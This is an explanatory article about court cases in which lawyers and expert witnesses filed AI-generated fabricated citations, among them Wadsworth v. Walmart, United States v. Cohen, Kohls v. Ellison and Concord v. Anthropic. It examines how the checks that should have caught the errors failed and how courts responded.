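In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, two of the three lawyers whose signatures appeared on a filing with fabricated citations had not read it. The Wadsworth family was suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire. On January 22, 2025, their lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence out of a trial. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Judge Kelly Rankin of the US District Court for the District of Wyoming described each lawyer's part in the *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025).

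Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan, a prominent national firm, drafted the motions, then uploaded his draft to MX2.law, the firm's own AI platform, and asked it for supporting cases. In one request he wrote "add more case law regarding motions in limine". In another he asked for a paragraph, supported by federal cases from Wyoming, arguing that it was speculation to blame the fire on a discarded cigarette. Like Reeves at Butler Snow, he had settled on the argument before looking for cases. He said he had never used AI this way before and admitted adding the results to the motions without verifying them.

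Ayala's supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, had suggested asking the court to exclude a term used in a deposition, and said he had no other involvement. Taly Goody was local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the state who sponsors out-of-state colleagues so they can appear in a single case there. She did not help draft the motions. Neither received a copy before Ayala filed them, and both said they had relied on his experience and reputation. They did not claim that he had used their signatures without permission.

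Rankin thought the lawyers would have had reason to be suspicious if they had just read the motions. None of the false citations pointed to a particular page. The unpublished ones gave only a court and a year, whereas a citation copied from Westlaw or Lexis includes the full date. These clues are easier to see in hindsight, and a supervisor might have mistaken them for sloppy formatting. They also wouldn't appear if an AI tool formatted its citations properly. Searching for one of the cases on Westlaw would have given better evidence that the citations were false.

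Ayala's reputation seems to have been deserved. Rankin noted that his other filings in the case all appeared to cite real decisions, many with Westlaw numbers. Morgan and Goody trusted him and had no way of knowing that he had used a different method for these motions.

Walmart and Jetson raised the possible use of AI in their response, filed on January 29, but Ayala said he first learned that the cases were in doubt on February 6, when Rankin issued a show-cause order. The lawyers withdrew the motions the next day, and on February 10 they admitted that an AI platform had invented the cases.

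Rankin fined Ayala $3,000, revoked his permission to appear and removed him from the case. He fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He called Morgan's reliance on Ayala "understandable" but held that a lawyer who signs a filing cannot delegate the duty to check it. He took no action against Morgan & Morgan, which showed that it had trained its staff not to use the software as Ayala had.

### United States v. Cohen: the wrong idea of who did the research

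In late 2023, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, sought an early end to his supervised release, the monitoring that follows a federal prison term. He had pleaded guilty to tax evasion, lying to banks and Congress, and campaign finance violations. His lawyer, David M. Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of *Mata*), filed the motion on November 29, five months after the *Mata* decision and in the same court. It described three nonexistent cases in which an appeals court had supposedly upheld early release from supervision.

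Furman (2024), in *Opinion and Order*, reconstructed the events from Schwartz's and Cohen's sworn declarations. Schwartz sent Cohen a draft of the motion in early November. Cohen showed it to another lawyer, E. Danya Perry, who had not yet formally joined the case, and passed her comments back to Schwartz. She suggested, among other things, that the motion cite a few cases granting early termination. On November 25, Cohen sent Schwartz three emails containing cases and summaries, which Schwartz put into the motion.

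Schwartz believed that he was using Perry's research. The emails came from Cohen and did not mention her, but she had suggested adding cases, and Schwartz recalled Cohen telling him that she would provide them. Cohen denied saying this. Schwartz did not look the cases up because he regarded Perry as a renowned and skilled trial lawyer. He swore that he would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen.

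Cohen had got the citations from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. He told the court he had taken it for a "super-charged search engine". He had no access to Westlaw, and he trusted Schwartz and his team to vet whatever he sent.

Perry had not seen the cases, though Schwartz thought she had found them. According to ABA Journal's *Fake citations in legal brief were generated by Google Bard AI program*, which draws on her letter to the judge, he also mistakenly believed that she was reviewing later drafts, which included the cases.

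Perry looked up the citations only after she entered the case. The government had opposed the motion without remarking on them. While preparing a reply for Cohen, Perry found that she could not verify the cited cases, and she told the court so in a footnote. Schwartz heard about the problem only when the court ordered him to explain himself. Perry argued that even a quick reading of the citations should have made him suspicious, partly because one case's docket number did not fit the criminal sentence the case described. Furman was less sure, because a reader could have taken it for the appeals court's docket number, and that court numbers its cases separately.

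Furman called Schwartz's conduct embarrassing and negligent, perhaps grossly negligent. But he believed Schwartz's account, and he could not impose a sanction without finding bad faith. He denied the motion for reasons unrelated to the false citations.

The judge did not sanction Cohen either. Courthouse News quotes his explanation that it would have been "downright irrational" for Cohen to knowingly give Schwartz fake cases, since Schwartz would probably find out. This is good evidence of Cohen's honesty, but the argument relies on the fact that lawyers normally look up the cases their clients send them. Cohen expected Schwartz to do so, but Schwartz did not.

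### Partial checks: a Melbourne murder trial and a citation tool

Lawyers defending a teenager charged with murder in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, checked some of the cases they cited, whereas Schwartz had checked none. Euronews (2025) reported in August that one of the lawyers, Rishi Nathwani, had apologized to Justice James Elliott for submissions containing invented quotations from a speech to the state legislature and nonexistent decisions of the court. Nathwani is a King's Counsel, a title given to senior barristers in Australia and Britain.

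According to CBS News, the defence lawyers had checked the initial citations and assumed that the others were correct. The prosecutor received the submissions and did not check them. The judge's associates, who help him with research, found the errors. AAP's *Judge sprays lawyers for filing error riddled AI papers* reports that no barrister or solicitor had signed the documents when they were filed, and that the defence admitted using AI.

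Checking a sample of citations makes sense when a person did the research, because a person's errors come from habits. Someone who copied the first few references accurately probably took the same care with the rest. A chatbot can give several genuine cases and then an invented one, so accurate early citations are much weaker evidence that the rest are real. Errors can also cluster, as they did in the first Butler Snow motion, so a check that starts at the top of a document and stops early could easily miss them.

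The press accounts don't give the prosecutor's reason for not checking, but the circumstances suggest one. Hearsay's *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (2025) describes the submissions as a joint document from prosecution and defence, written because the judge had asked about a particular issue. That is compatible with the defence drafting them and the prosecution adopting them. Both sides and two psychiatrists agreed that the boy had been mentally impaired when he killed the victim, so the prosecution wasn't looking for weaknesses in the defence's argument. Nobody had a motive to attack the document, whereas the opposing lawyers in *Mata* and *Johnson v. Dunn* did.

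As in *Lacey*, there were still errors after the warning. Elliott called for revised submissions, and according to Hearsay these referred to legislation that does not exist. The errors delayed the case by a day. On August 14 Elliott found the boy not guilty because of mental impairment. The citations probably did not affect the result, given how much the two sides already agreed on.

A lawyer can also respond to a warning by checking the wrong thing. In *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates*, a whistleblower case in Virginia, the AI model Claude 3 Opus gave the wrong Westlaw numbers for two real cases. Guyer (2024) explained in *Declaration of Thad M. Guyer* that a Lexis add-in for his word processor had reported both as not found. He searched by case name, found both, and did not notice that the numbers were wrong. He had checked that the cases existed when he needed to check that the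 citations matched them. Checking whether the cases supported his filing would have revealed another error, because he conceded that one of them, *United States v. Mosby*, had not done what the filing claimed.

### Who believed that someone else had checked

The lawyers and clients in these cases explained their reliance in sworn statements or in court, except the Victorian prosecutor, whose reason is unknown.

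| Hand-off | Who relied on whom | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey*: Copeland's outline goes to K&L Gates | Vahedy and Keech believed Copeland's citations were sound, and Vahedy thought someone had checked them | Long experience of working with Copeland, and Vahedy's earlier job at his firm |
| *Lacey*: the draft goes back for filing | Copeland assumed the drafters had checked it, and Keech presumed Ellis George would | K&L Gates had done the drafting, and Ellis George had taken on the filing |
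| *Wadsworth*: Ayala files under three signatures | Morgan and Goody relied on Ayala | His experience and reputation |
| *Cohen*: the client sends cases to his lawyer | Cohen trusted Schwartz's team to vet them | He had no legal database himself |
| *Cohen*: the lawyer adds the cases to the motion | Schwartz believed Perry had found them | Her comments on the draft, and her reputation |
| Victoria: the defence submits | The defence trusted the citations it had not checked | The initial ones were correct |
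| Victoria: the prosecution receives the document | The prosecution did not check it | Unknown |
| *Iovino*: Guyer writes for a team from three firms | His co-counsel relied on him | Guyer's view that co-counsel are not expected to cite-check each other |

Most of these grounds concern a person's standing or role. None of the lawyers swore that anyone had told them a check had been done. A good reputation is real evidence that a colleague does not invent cases, and some evidence that they usually look things up. It is weak evidence that they looked up the cases in a particular document, especially if it is a rough outline by a partner about to start a trial.

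In *Lacey* and *Cohen*, each side plausibly believed that the other had checked the citations or would check them, so no one did. In *Lacey*, Vahedy thought they had been checked before the outline reached him, while Copeland thought they would be checked afterwards. In *Cohen*, Cohen expected his lawyer to check them, and Schwartz assumed that a careful lawyer had already found the cases. The two firms in *Lacey* later disagreed about whose brief it was. Keech swore that Copeland and Vahedy had been primarily responsible for the briefing, but Ellis George told Wilner that Copeland had not had primary responsibility for drafting the brief.

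The lawyers' accounts of what they believed are probably accurate, even if they make the beliefs sound more considered than they were. Lawyers facing punishment have an interest in saying that they trusted a respected colleague, and Schwartz escaped a sanction because Furman believed him on this point. But Cohen did not dispute that Schwartz sincerely thought the cases were Perry's, and Keech's admission that he never confirmed the cite-check did not help his firm.

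Asking where the citations came from would have been enough to catch the fabrications in *Cohen*, if Schwartz is right that he would have researched the cases had he known their source. It might also have been enough in *Lacey*, because Copeland does not seem to have been hiding his use of AI and disclosed it once Wilner asked. Asking would have helped less in *Iovino*, where the whole team knew that Guyer used AI and still left the citations to him.

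The lawyers in that case also missed a warning. The defendant's response to Guyer's filing complained of "ChatGPT run amok", and Guyer forwarded it to six lawyers at the three firms without reading it. He assumed at least one of them would read it, while they assumed he would. No one did, and Guyer learned of the errors from the court.

The remedies differ in who checks the citations. Morgan & Morgan added a notice to its AI platform telling users to verify the results independently, which leaves the check with the person who had skipped it. On Iovino's side, the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, promised to assign a lawyer to cite-check everything Guyer wrote for the rest of the case.

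## A misinformation expert's declaration in Kohls v. Ellison

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's lawyers relied on a scholar writing about his own subject, whereas the lawyers in *Lacey*, *Cohen* and *Wadsworth* relied on colleagues they took to be careful. Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford University, studies deception and technology, and his expert declaration was about false information made with AI. It cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. His later sworn account of how he wrote it makes this one of the few cases with direct evidence of why an expert's knowledge didn't prevent such errors.

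### What the declaration was for

A 2023 Minnesota law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of a person in the run-up to an election without that person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or sway the result. A deepfake is a realistic fake video, recording or image of a person. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024, arguing that the law violates freedom of speech. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the suit.

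One issue was counterspeech, which means answering a falsehood with the truth. American courts generally prefer it to a ban, so Attorney General Keith Ellison needed evidence that it works poorly against deepfakes. On November 1 his office filed declarations by Hancock and by Jevin West, who directs a misinformation research center at the University of Washington. Hancock's declaration was twelve pages long and had fifteen citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). He charged $600 an hour and signed the declaration under penalty of perjury.

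Hancock used both fabricated citations to support points that mattered to the counterspeech argument. In paragraph 19 he wrote that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than written misinformation, because video engages several senses and creates "a stronger illusion of authenticity". He cited De keersmaecker and Roets, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity". In paragraph 21 he wrote that people may struggle to tell real from fake even when they know that deepfakes exist, and cited Hwang, Zhang and Wang, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". The first title repeats the phrase "illusion of authenticity" from the sentence it was cited for, much as the false cases in the Butler Snow motions restated the lawyers' propositions.

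### The bullet points and the placeholder

Hancock explained himself in a second declaration on November 27, and Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reprints its main passages. He began by surveying the literature with the academic search engine Google Scholar and GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. He also had GPT-4o summarize articles. He said he was "already familiar with many" of them, which the plaintiffs' lawyers took to mean that he had never read the others. His wording is consistent with that, but he could have read them afterwards.

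He described the drafting as having two parts, "the substance and the citations". For the substance, he outlined the sections in Microsoft Word and listed the main points under each. Sometimes he pasted the bullet points into GPT-4o and asked it to turn them into prose. The points for paragraphs 19 and 21 ended with "[cite]", a reminder to add the reference later. He could not remember the exact wording of his prompts, but thought he had asked in each case for a short paragraph based on three points, with the note at the end.

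GPT-4o returned paragraphs that already included references. Hancock wrote that it "must have interpreted my note to myself as a command". That is a reasonable guess, since the most likely response to a request ending in "[cite]" includes a citation. His prompts, as he reconstructed them, did not name the source he had in mind.

Hancock pasted the paragraphs back into Word and edited the declaration "extensively as to its substance". By then the notes had disappeared. "Without the '[cite]' placeholders, I overlooked the two hallucinated citations," he wrote. Techdirt points out that writers often leave marks like this so that they can search for them later. A search would have found nothing in these two paragraphs, because what looked like finished references had replaced the placeholders, and his procedure gave him no other reason to go back to them.

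That accounts for the paragraphs better than for the bibliography, where the Hwang article had a volume number, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent code that links to an academic article online. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024) reports that Hancock made his citation list with GPT-4o and Google Scholar, and that GPT-4o also listed the wrong authors for the real study. The Hwang entry can't have come from Google Scholar, because the plaintiffs' lawyers searched there and didn't find the article. Each fabricated citation appeared in both the text and the bibliography, so compiling the list gave him another chance to notice it.

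Hancock wrote this account after someone had caught the errors. The plaintiffs noted that ChatGPT's logs of past sessions would show his actual prompts, and asked the state to have him preserve them. The state's lawyers replied that they had passed the request to Hancock's lawyer. The judge's ruling does not mention the logs. Still, the account includes several details that a person trying to look careful would have left out, and the judge called it plausible.

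### What the state's lawyers reviewed

Ellison's office told the court that it had relied on Hancock "to draft the substance of the expert declaration" and to identify the supporting literature, and had not known about the false citations. *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the two groups representing the plaintiffs, quotes both statements. Ellison's lawyers clearly paid attention to Hancock's conclusions, because their brief used the declaration to argue that counterspeech is insufficient, but none of the filings describes a cite-check.

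The court's docket, reproduced in Hefter's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), shows that the office filed the declaration on November 1, the day it was due, marked that upload as an error, and filed it again the same day. So someone there handled the document at least twice that day, and clicking the Hwang link would have brought up an error page.

It isn't clear whether the office knew that Hancock would use AI. According to Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI*, he did not answer this question and the office would not comment beyond its filings.

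### How other people found the errors

The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court on November 15 to exclude both declarations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law* quotes the part of their brief on the Hwang article. The lawyers followed the DOI link and got a "not found" page. They searched Google and Bing for the full title and part of it, and Google Scholar for anything by Hwang on deepfakes. The journal is real, but they found unrelated articles on the cited pages.

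The journal's contents page was the strongest evidence because it lists everything in the issue. A dead link may be a typing error, and a search engine may have missed the article. The lawyers attached the contents page as an exhibit. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* quotes them considering whether the dead link was a copying mistake and answering, "It's not. The article doesn't exist."

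Their brief identified only one fabricated citation. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, read it, checked the declaration's other sources and reported on November 19 that he couldn't find the De keersmaecker and Roets article either. He did not mention the study cited with the wrong authors. That study was real, so a search for its title would have found it. According to Government Technology's *Judge Blasts Stanford AI Expert's Credibility Over Fake, AI-Created Sources*, the model had made up four authors for it, and Hancock disclosed this himself.

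Volokh and the plaintiffs' lawyers checked the citations by typing their titles into search engines, which required no knowledge of the psychology of deepfakes. Hancock or anyone in Ellison's office could have done the same before filing.

### Why his expertise did not help

Hancock also knew that language models can invent information. He had published at least five papers on AI and communication since ChatGPT came out, and the plaintiffs quoted him telling Stanford's news service in February 2023 that language models can "make stuff up". But he said he never meant GPT-4o to supply a citation. A warning about invented references is most useful to someone asking for references, and he thought he was asking for prose. This only partly excuses him, because he knew a model had written the paragraphs, and his expertise gave him good reason to check any factual detail in them.

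One possible explanation is that he knew the field and believed the claims, so a missing source made no difference to him. There is good evidence that he believed them, since he swore that he stood "firmly behind all of the substantive points" and that for both paragraphs he had in mind a real article that he knew well. For paragraph 19 it was an editorial he had written with Jeremy Bailenson, already cited two paragraphs earlier. He did not need to look up either article to know what it said. Matthew Reeves of Butler Snow was in much the same position with his legal points.

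Hancock's confidence in the claims explains why he saw no reason to look up the invented articles, but not why he forgot to add the real ones after leaving himself notes to do so.

Hancock's belief also went somewhat further than his evidence. His editorial says only that deepfakes have "the potential" to deceive more than words do, and his own summary of it says that audiovisual falsehoods "may" be more likely to win trust. Paragraph 19 had no such qualification, and he might have softened it if he had checked it against the editorial. The plaintiffs argued that the editorial doesn't support paragraph 19 because it reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. The examples in that passage, such as court transcripts and interrogation videos, weaken this objection because they concern whether people can tell that a speaker is lying, not whether they believe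 a faked video.

Hancock said he had overlooked the invented titles, and never claimed to have read and believed them. He also missed four wrong names in the garbled citation, which had a genuine title, so he probably wasn't reading the entries closely enough for a convincing title to make much difference. The invented titles were plausible, and it is possible that they fooled him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024) reports that when another professor searched Google for the De keersmaecker and Roets reference, the AI summary above the results treated the article as real, but that is weak evidence that the title would fool a specialist.

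The plaintiffs argued that a careful review would have turned up articles he had never heard of. This is fair, though his field publishes so quickly that an unfamiliar title from 2023 need not alarm a researcher. The fake citations probably had to be somewhat plausible to escape his notice, since he would have been more likely to spot an obviously absurd one while editing the text around it.

The best-supported explanation is that the declaration fell outside Hancock's usual checking routine. He admitted that he typically validates citations with reference software when he writes academic articles but had not done so for the declaration. The admission made him look worse, which is a reason to believe it. Reference software builds a bibliography from a library of records, usually imported from databases or publishers' websites. An invented article has no record to import, and the software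 would have filled in the correct author names for the real study. Using it in the ordinary way would probably have exposed or prevented all three errors.

This check works regardless of what the author knows or whether anyone suspects an error. Hancock's journal articles went through it but his court filing did not, and the check, rather than his knowledge, had apparently kept his references accurate. Ellison's lawyers trusted him to identify the literature, as most people would trust an established scholar, but his reputation was built on published papers and reflected the procedures used for them. Rudwin Ayala's colleagues in *Wadsworth* made a similar mistake.

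The record does not show why Hancock skipped the software. He may have had no occasion to open it, since a court, unlike a journal, doesn't expect a formatted bibliography. Nobody on record blamed the deadline, which came three weeks after the plaintiffs asked for the injunction. According to Minnesota Reformer, he had been an expert witness in at least a dozen other cases and did not answer when it asked whether he had used AI in any of them. It is therefore unclear whether he usually prepared court documents this way.

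### His defence and the plaintiffs' reply

Hancock apologized and said he had not meant to mislead anyone. He defended his use of AI, writing that GPT-4o improved the "quality and efficiency" of his work and that academics and students use it widely for research and drafting. He said the placeholder problem had affected only those two paragraphs. Ellison's office asked to file a corrected declaration after the deadline, arguing that its neglect was excusable and the substance would stay the same. It would not object to the judge excluding the original if she refused the request.

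The plaintiffs opposed the correction. They argued that Hancock could not have edited the declaration extensively, as he claimed, because he would have noticed the fictitious articles. They quoted him without the words "as to its substance", which weakens their argument, since someone can thoroughly rework a document's argument without looking at its references. But the plaintiffs could fairly reply that the references in an expert declaration are part of its substance, because the judge relies on them to assess the claims.

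The plaintiffs also argued that ChatGPT had in effect written the declaration and was not an expert. Hancock said he had only "sometimes" used it to draft, and without the logs neither side could show how much of the text was his. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) compares his citations to ornaments on a Christmas tree, interchangeable decorations on opinions he already held. The comparison is unkind but close to what happened in paragraphs 19 and 21, where he wrote the claim first and left the source for later. Many scholars draft this way, and it does no harm if they go back to find the source and change any claim it doesn't support.

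### The order of January 10, 2025

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's testimony in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She did not dispute that he was qualified to give an opinion on AI and deepfakes, accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose, and did not fault him for using AI in research. But she wrote that, even if his claims were accurate, swearing to a document with fake citations "shatters his credibility with this Court".

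The judge found it "particularly troubling" that Hancock had not checked the declaration's citations with the software he used for academic articles. She would have expected a witness to take more care over a document signed under penalty of perjury than over an article. She is surely right about the obligation, but Hancock's checking routine was for articles. For the declaration, there was only the threat of punishment for a knowingly false statement, which gave him no particular reason to check because he did not know the citations were false.

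Because courts apply looser evidence rules to preliminary injunctions, Provinzino did not examine the expert evidence as fully as she would have before a trial. She considered each expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility, and on that basis admitted West's declaration, which addressed many of the same topics as Hancock's. She decided not to consider Hancock's testimony at all, so the request to file a corrected version of his declaration became moot. She imposed no fine, accepted Ellison's statement that his office had been unaware of the errors, and suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses about their use of AI.

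In a separate order the same day, Provinzino ruled for Minnesota despite the exclusion, denying the injunction for reasons unrelated to how deepfakes affect viewers. She held that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, which he labeled as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to sue.

### What the Eighth Circuit affirmed

The decision that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit issued in the case on February 9, 2026, concerned the injunction. Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an entry in an online tracker of AI citation cases, reports instead that the court affirmed the ruling on Hancock that day. Provinzino's order on the experts is number 46 on the docket, and her order refusing the injunction is number 47. The notice of appeal lists number 47 and the judgment that followed it, but not number 46. The tracker cites the expert order as 2025 WL 66514, while Civil Rights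 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives 2025 WL 66765 for the injunction order.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) prints long extracts from Chief Judge Steven Colloton's opinion. The three judges agreed that Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because a video labeled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. They also held that Provinzino had not abused her discretion in refusing Franson an injunction after an unexplained sixteen-month delay. They did not decide the constitutional question, and the extracts contain nothing about Hancock or his citations.

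Neither side had much reason to raise the subject on appeal, since the plaintiffs had already got the expert's testimony excluded and the state had won without it. The plaintiffs' lawyers' case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), describes the appeal as a challenge to the rulings on standing and the injunction. It adds that the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., the social media company.

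Provinzino's ruling on Hancock is therefore a trial judge's decision that no appeals court has reviewed. It also applies only to the request for a preliminary injunction, so Minnesota could offer expert evidence on counterspeech again if the case goes further.

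## Citations that lawyers put into an expert's declaration

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, no one described checking Jeff Hancock's references before the state filed his declaration. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), a lawyer swore that the expert, her lawyers and a cite-checking team had all opened and read an article cited in a footnote. The footnote still gave the wrong title and named two authors who had not written the article.

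### One million records or twenty-five million

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduces copyrighted song lyrics on request. By the spring of 2025 the two sides were arguing over how many user prompts and Claude responses Anthropic had to hand over. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who was deciding the pre-trial disputes, had already ordered a "statistically significant sample". Anthropic offered about 1 million records, and the publishers wanted about 25 million.

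They disagreed about the relative margin of error, which is how far an estimate may be from the true figure, as a fraction of that figure. Both sides expected about 6 relevant records in every 100,000, so a 25% margin allows the estimate to be off by 1.5 records per 100,000 in either direction, and a 5% margin by 0.3. The usual formula for the sample size is n = z²(1 − p) / (ε²p), where p is the expected rate (0.00006), ε is the margin, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A margin of 0.25 gives a sample of about 1.02 million records, and a margin of 0.05 gives about 25.6 million. The second sample is 25 times larger because its margin is one-fifth the size and the formula squares the margin.

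Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic with a master's degree in statistics, defended the 25% figure in a declaration that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025) dates to April 30. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025) reports that she called the figure "extensively supported by peer-reviewed research". The statement was in paragraph 9, and the first source in footnote 3 was supposed to support it.

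### Where the title and authors came from

Latham & Watkins, a large international firm, represented Anthropic. Ivana Dukanovic, one of its associates, explained the footnote on May 15, two days after the publishers' lawyers challenged it in court. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025) swore that an associate had found the article with a Google search, as possible extra support for Chen's testimony. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation.

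| Element | Footnote 3 as filed | The article at the link |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" | "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", with a subtitle about setting the margin of error in proportion to the rate |
| Journal | *The American Statistician* | The same |
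| Year | Correct | |
| Volume and pages | Correct, after the cite-checkers had corrected them | |
| Link | Correct | |

This garbled citation would pass an existence check by someone who follows the link, which leads to an article, but a search for the title finds nothing.

That probably explains why the accounts seem to conflict. Before Latham explained itself, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) reported that the article didn't seem to exist "at that citation or at that URL". Dukanovic swore that the link was correct, and van Keulen later accepted this. A reader who followed the link looking for "A Statistician's Guide" would have found a different article and could reasonably have concluded that the cited one wasn't there.

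The false title, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data," is some evidence for Dukanovic's account. It mentions neither rare events nor margins of error and would suit almost any article in a statistics journal, as one would expect if Claude had the journal's name but not the claim the source was meant to support. When lawyers or experts asked a chatbot to support a claim, the invented sources tended to restate it, as Hancock's "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity" did.

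The publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details it was given about the article. Dukanovic mentions giving it only the link, and doesn't say whether Claude could open it. The most likely explanation, which the record doesn't confirm, is that Claude couldn't open the link and had only the web address to work from. Addresses of journal articles often include codes for the journal and the year, the two details that Dukanovic says Claude got right. Claude would have had to guess the title and authors.

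Either way, the job was to copy details from one page to another, and a journal's citation export or Hancock's reference software would have transferred the title and authors unchanged.

### A support check that passed

Dukanovic described several stages of review. The Latham team that edited and cite-checked the declaration clicked the link, reviewed the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers. Chen and her lawyers read the full declaration and each cited source before filing it, and Chen read the article again to prepare for the May 13 hearing. At each stage, a reviewer with the article could have compared its first page with the footnote.

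None of them noticed the title or the authors, and they missed two smaller errors that had also crept in while Claude was formatting the citations:

- Footnote 2 called a source "Sample Size Estimation". Its title is "Computing Necessary Sample Size".
- Footnote 3 named the author of its third source as "Lower Windward Environmental LLC". The company is called Windward Environmental LLC.

A support check can succeed without anyone reading the title in the footnote. The checker clicks the link, finds the passage about margins of error, and compares it with the declaration's claim. The article's real title and authors are on the screen, but the checker doesn't need them for this comparison. An identity check requires comparing the footnote with the article's first page, word by word, which is tedious and can seem pointless to someone who has just read the article and found that it supports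 the declaration.

The Latham team was also poorly placed to notice the mistake because it already knew which article the footnote was meant to cite. The publishers' lawyers had to work from the footnote itself. They told van Keulen that the journal had confirmed that no such study existed. Dutant, who lectures on epistemology (the theory of knowledge) at King's College London, had confirmed in writing that he had never worked with Staffel, a philosophy professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. Both are real academics, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the error.

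Oddly, the checkers corrected the volume and page numbers but missed the errors next to them. They may have been looking for the errors people make. A person copying a citation often gets a digit wrong but almost never replaces the whole title, so an experienced checker may look hard at the numbers and skim the words. The three smaller errors are consistent with this, since all were in names or titles. But Dukanovic did not say who did the check or what instructions they had, and experiments on noticing errors are a better test of the idea than one firm's account.

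The mistake was easy to find once someone looked for it. When the publishers' lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, raised it at the start of the hearing, Sarang Damle of Latham pulled up the declaration and soon suggested that the study might be real and the authors' names wrong. He was right, though the title was also wrong. Damle complained that Oppenheim had been "sandbagging" the firm by not telling it beforehand. Oppenheim said his side had discovered the problem within the past day.

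### What the publishers still disputed

On May 16, the publishers argued in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that the court still did not know how Chen had prepared her declaration. They called Dukanovic's account hearsay because she was a lawyer reporting what the witness had done. They wanted to know how much Chen herself had used Claude and whether she had relied on the false information. At the hearing, Oppenheim had asked van Keulen to question Chen about AI before her lawyers could speak to her, but the judge declined at that point.

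This objection has some force. Dukanovic could testify from her own knowledge that she had asked Claude to format the citation, but Chen was the best witness to what Chen had read and when. Dukanovic's wording also leaves some doubt about the article's role. She describes it both as something Chen "reviewed and relied upon" and as possible additional support the firm had found for an opinion Chen already held. Both descriptions can be true if Chen read the article before signing, but they suggest that the opinion came before the citation, as with Hancock and with Matthew Reeves of Butler Snow.

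The publishers also objected that the real article does not support what Chen wrote. The article recommends a relative margin of error between 10% and 50% for rare events. Wider margins give imprecise results, and narrower ones require samples too large for many studies. Chen had proposed 25%, which Anthropic called "widely accepted for extremely rare events" in its brief. Latham considered the article "entirely consistent" with her testimony because 25% falls within the range.

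Both sides had a point, because the article supports 25% as an acceptable margin but gives equal support to 10%. By the same formula, a 10% margin would require about 6.4 million records, more than six times Anthropic's offer. The team's support check therefore passed on a generous reading. A stricter checker might have asked whether the article supported 25% over the other figures in its range, since the dispute was about which figure to use.

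### The ruling on Chen's declaration

Van Keulen's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 23, 2025) struck paragraph 9 of the declaration, left the rest in place and imposed no fine. The publishers had asked her to exclude the whole declaration, as the judge in *Kohls* had done with Hancock's. She wrote that the issue "undermines the overall credibility of Ms. Chen's written declaration" and that this was a factor in her conclusion.

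She called the invented title and authors "a plain and simple AI hallucination", rejecting Latham's description of them as an honest citation mistake. But she thought the problem "not quite so grave as it at first appeared", because the article existed, the link worked and a person had found it with Google. For those reasons she distinguished *Kohls*, where the judge had written about experts and lawyers who give up their own judgment to AI.

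The cite-check still troubled her. She wrote that it was unclear how a complete change of title "could have escaped correction during manual cite-check by a human being". She did not find that Latham had invented the check, but her doubt is understandable, because the firm had an obvious interest in saying it had done one and the people who did it gave no sworn account. Still, a firm making up an excuse would more likely have blamed a rushed or forgotten check than claimed that people clicked the link, read the article and missed its title. The corrected page numbers also suggest that someone worked on the citation after Claude produced it. The firm's sworn account is probably true.

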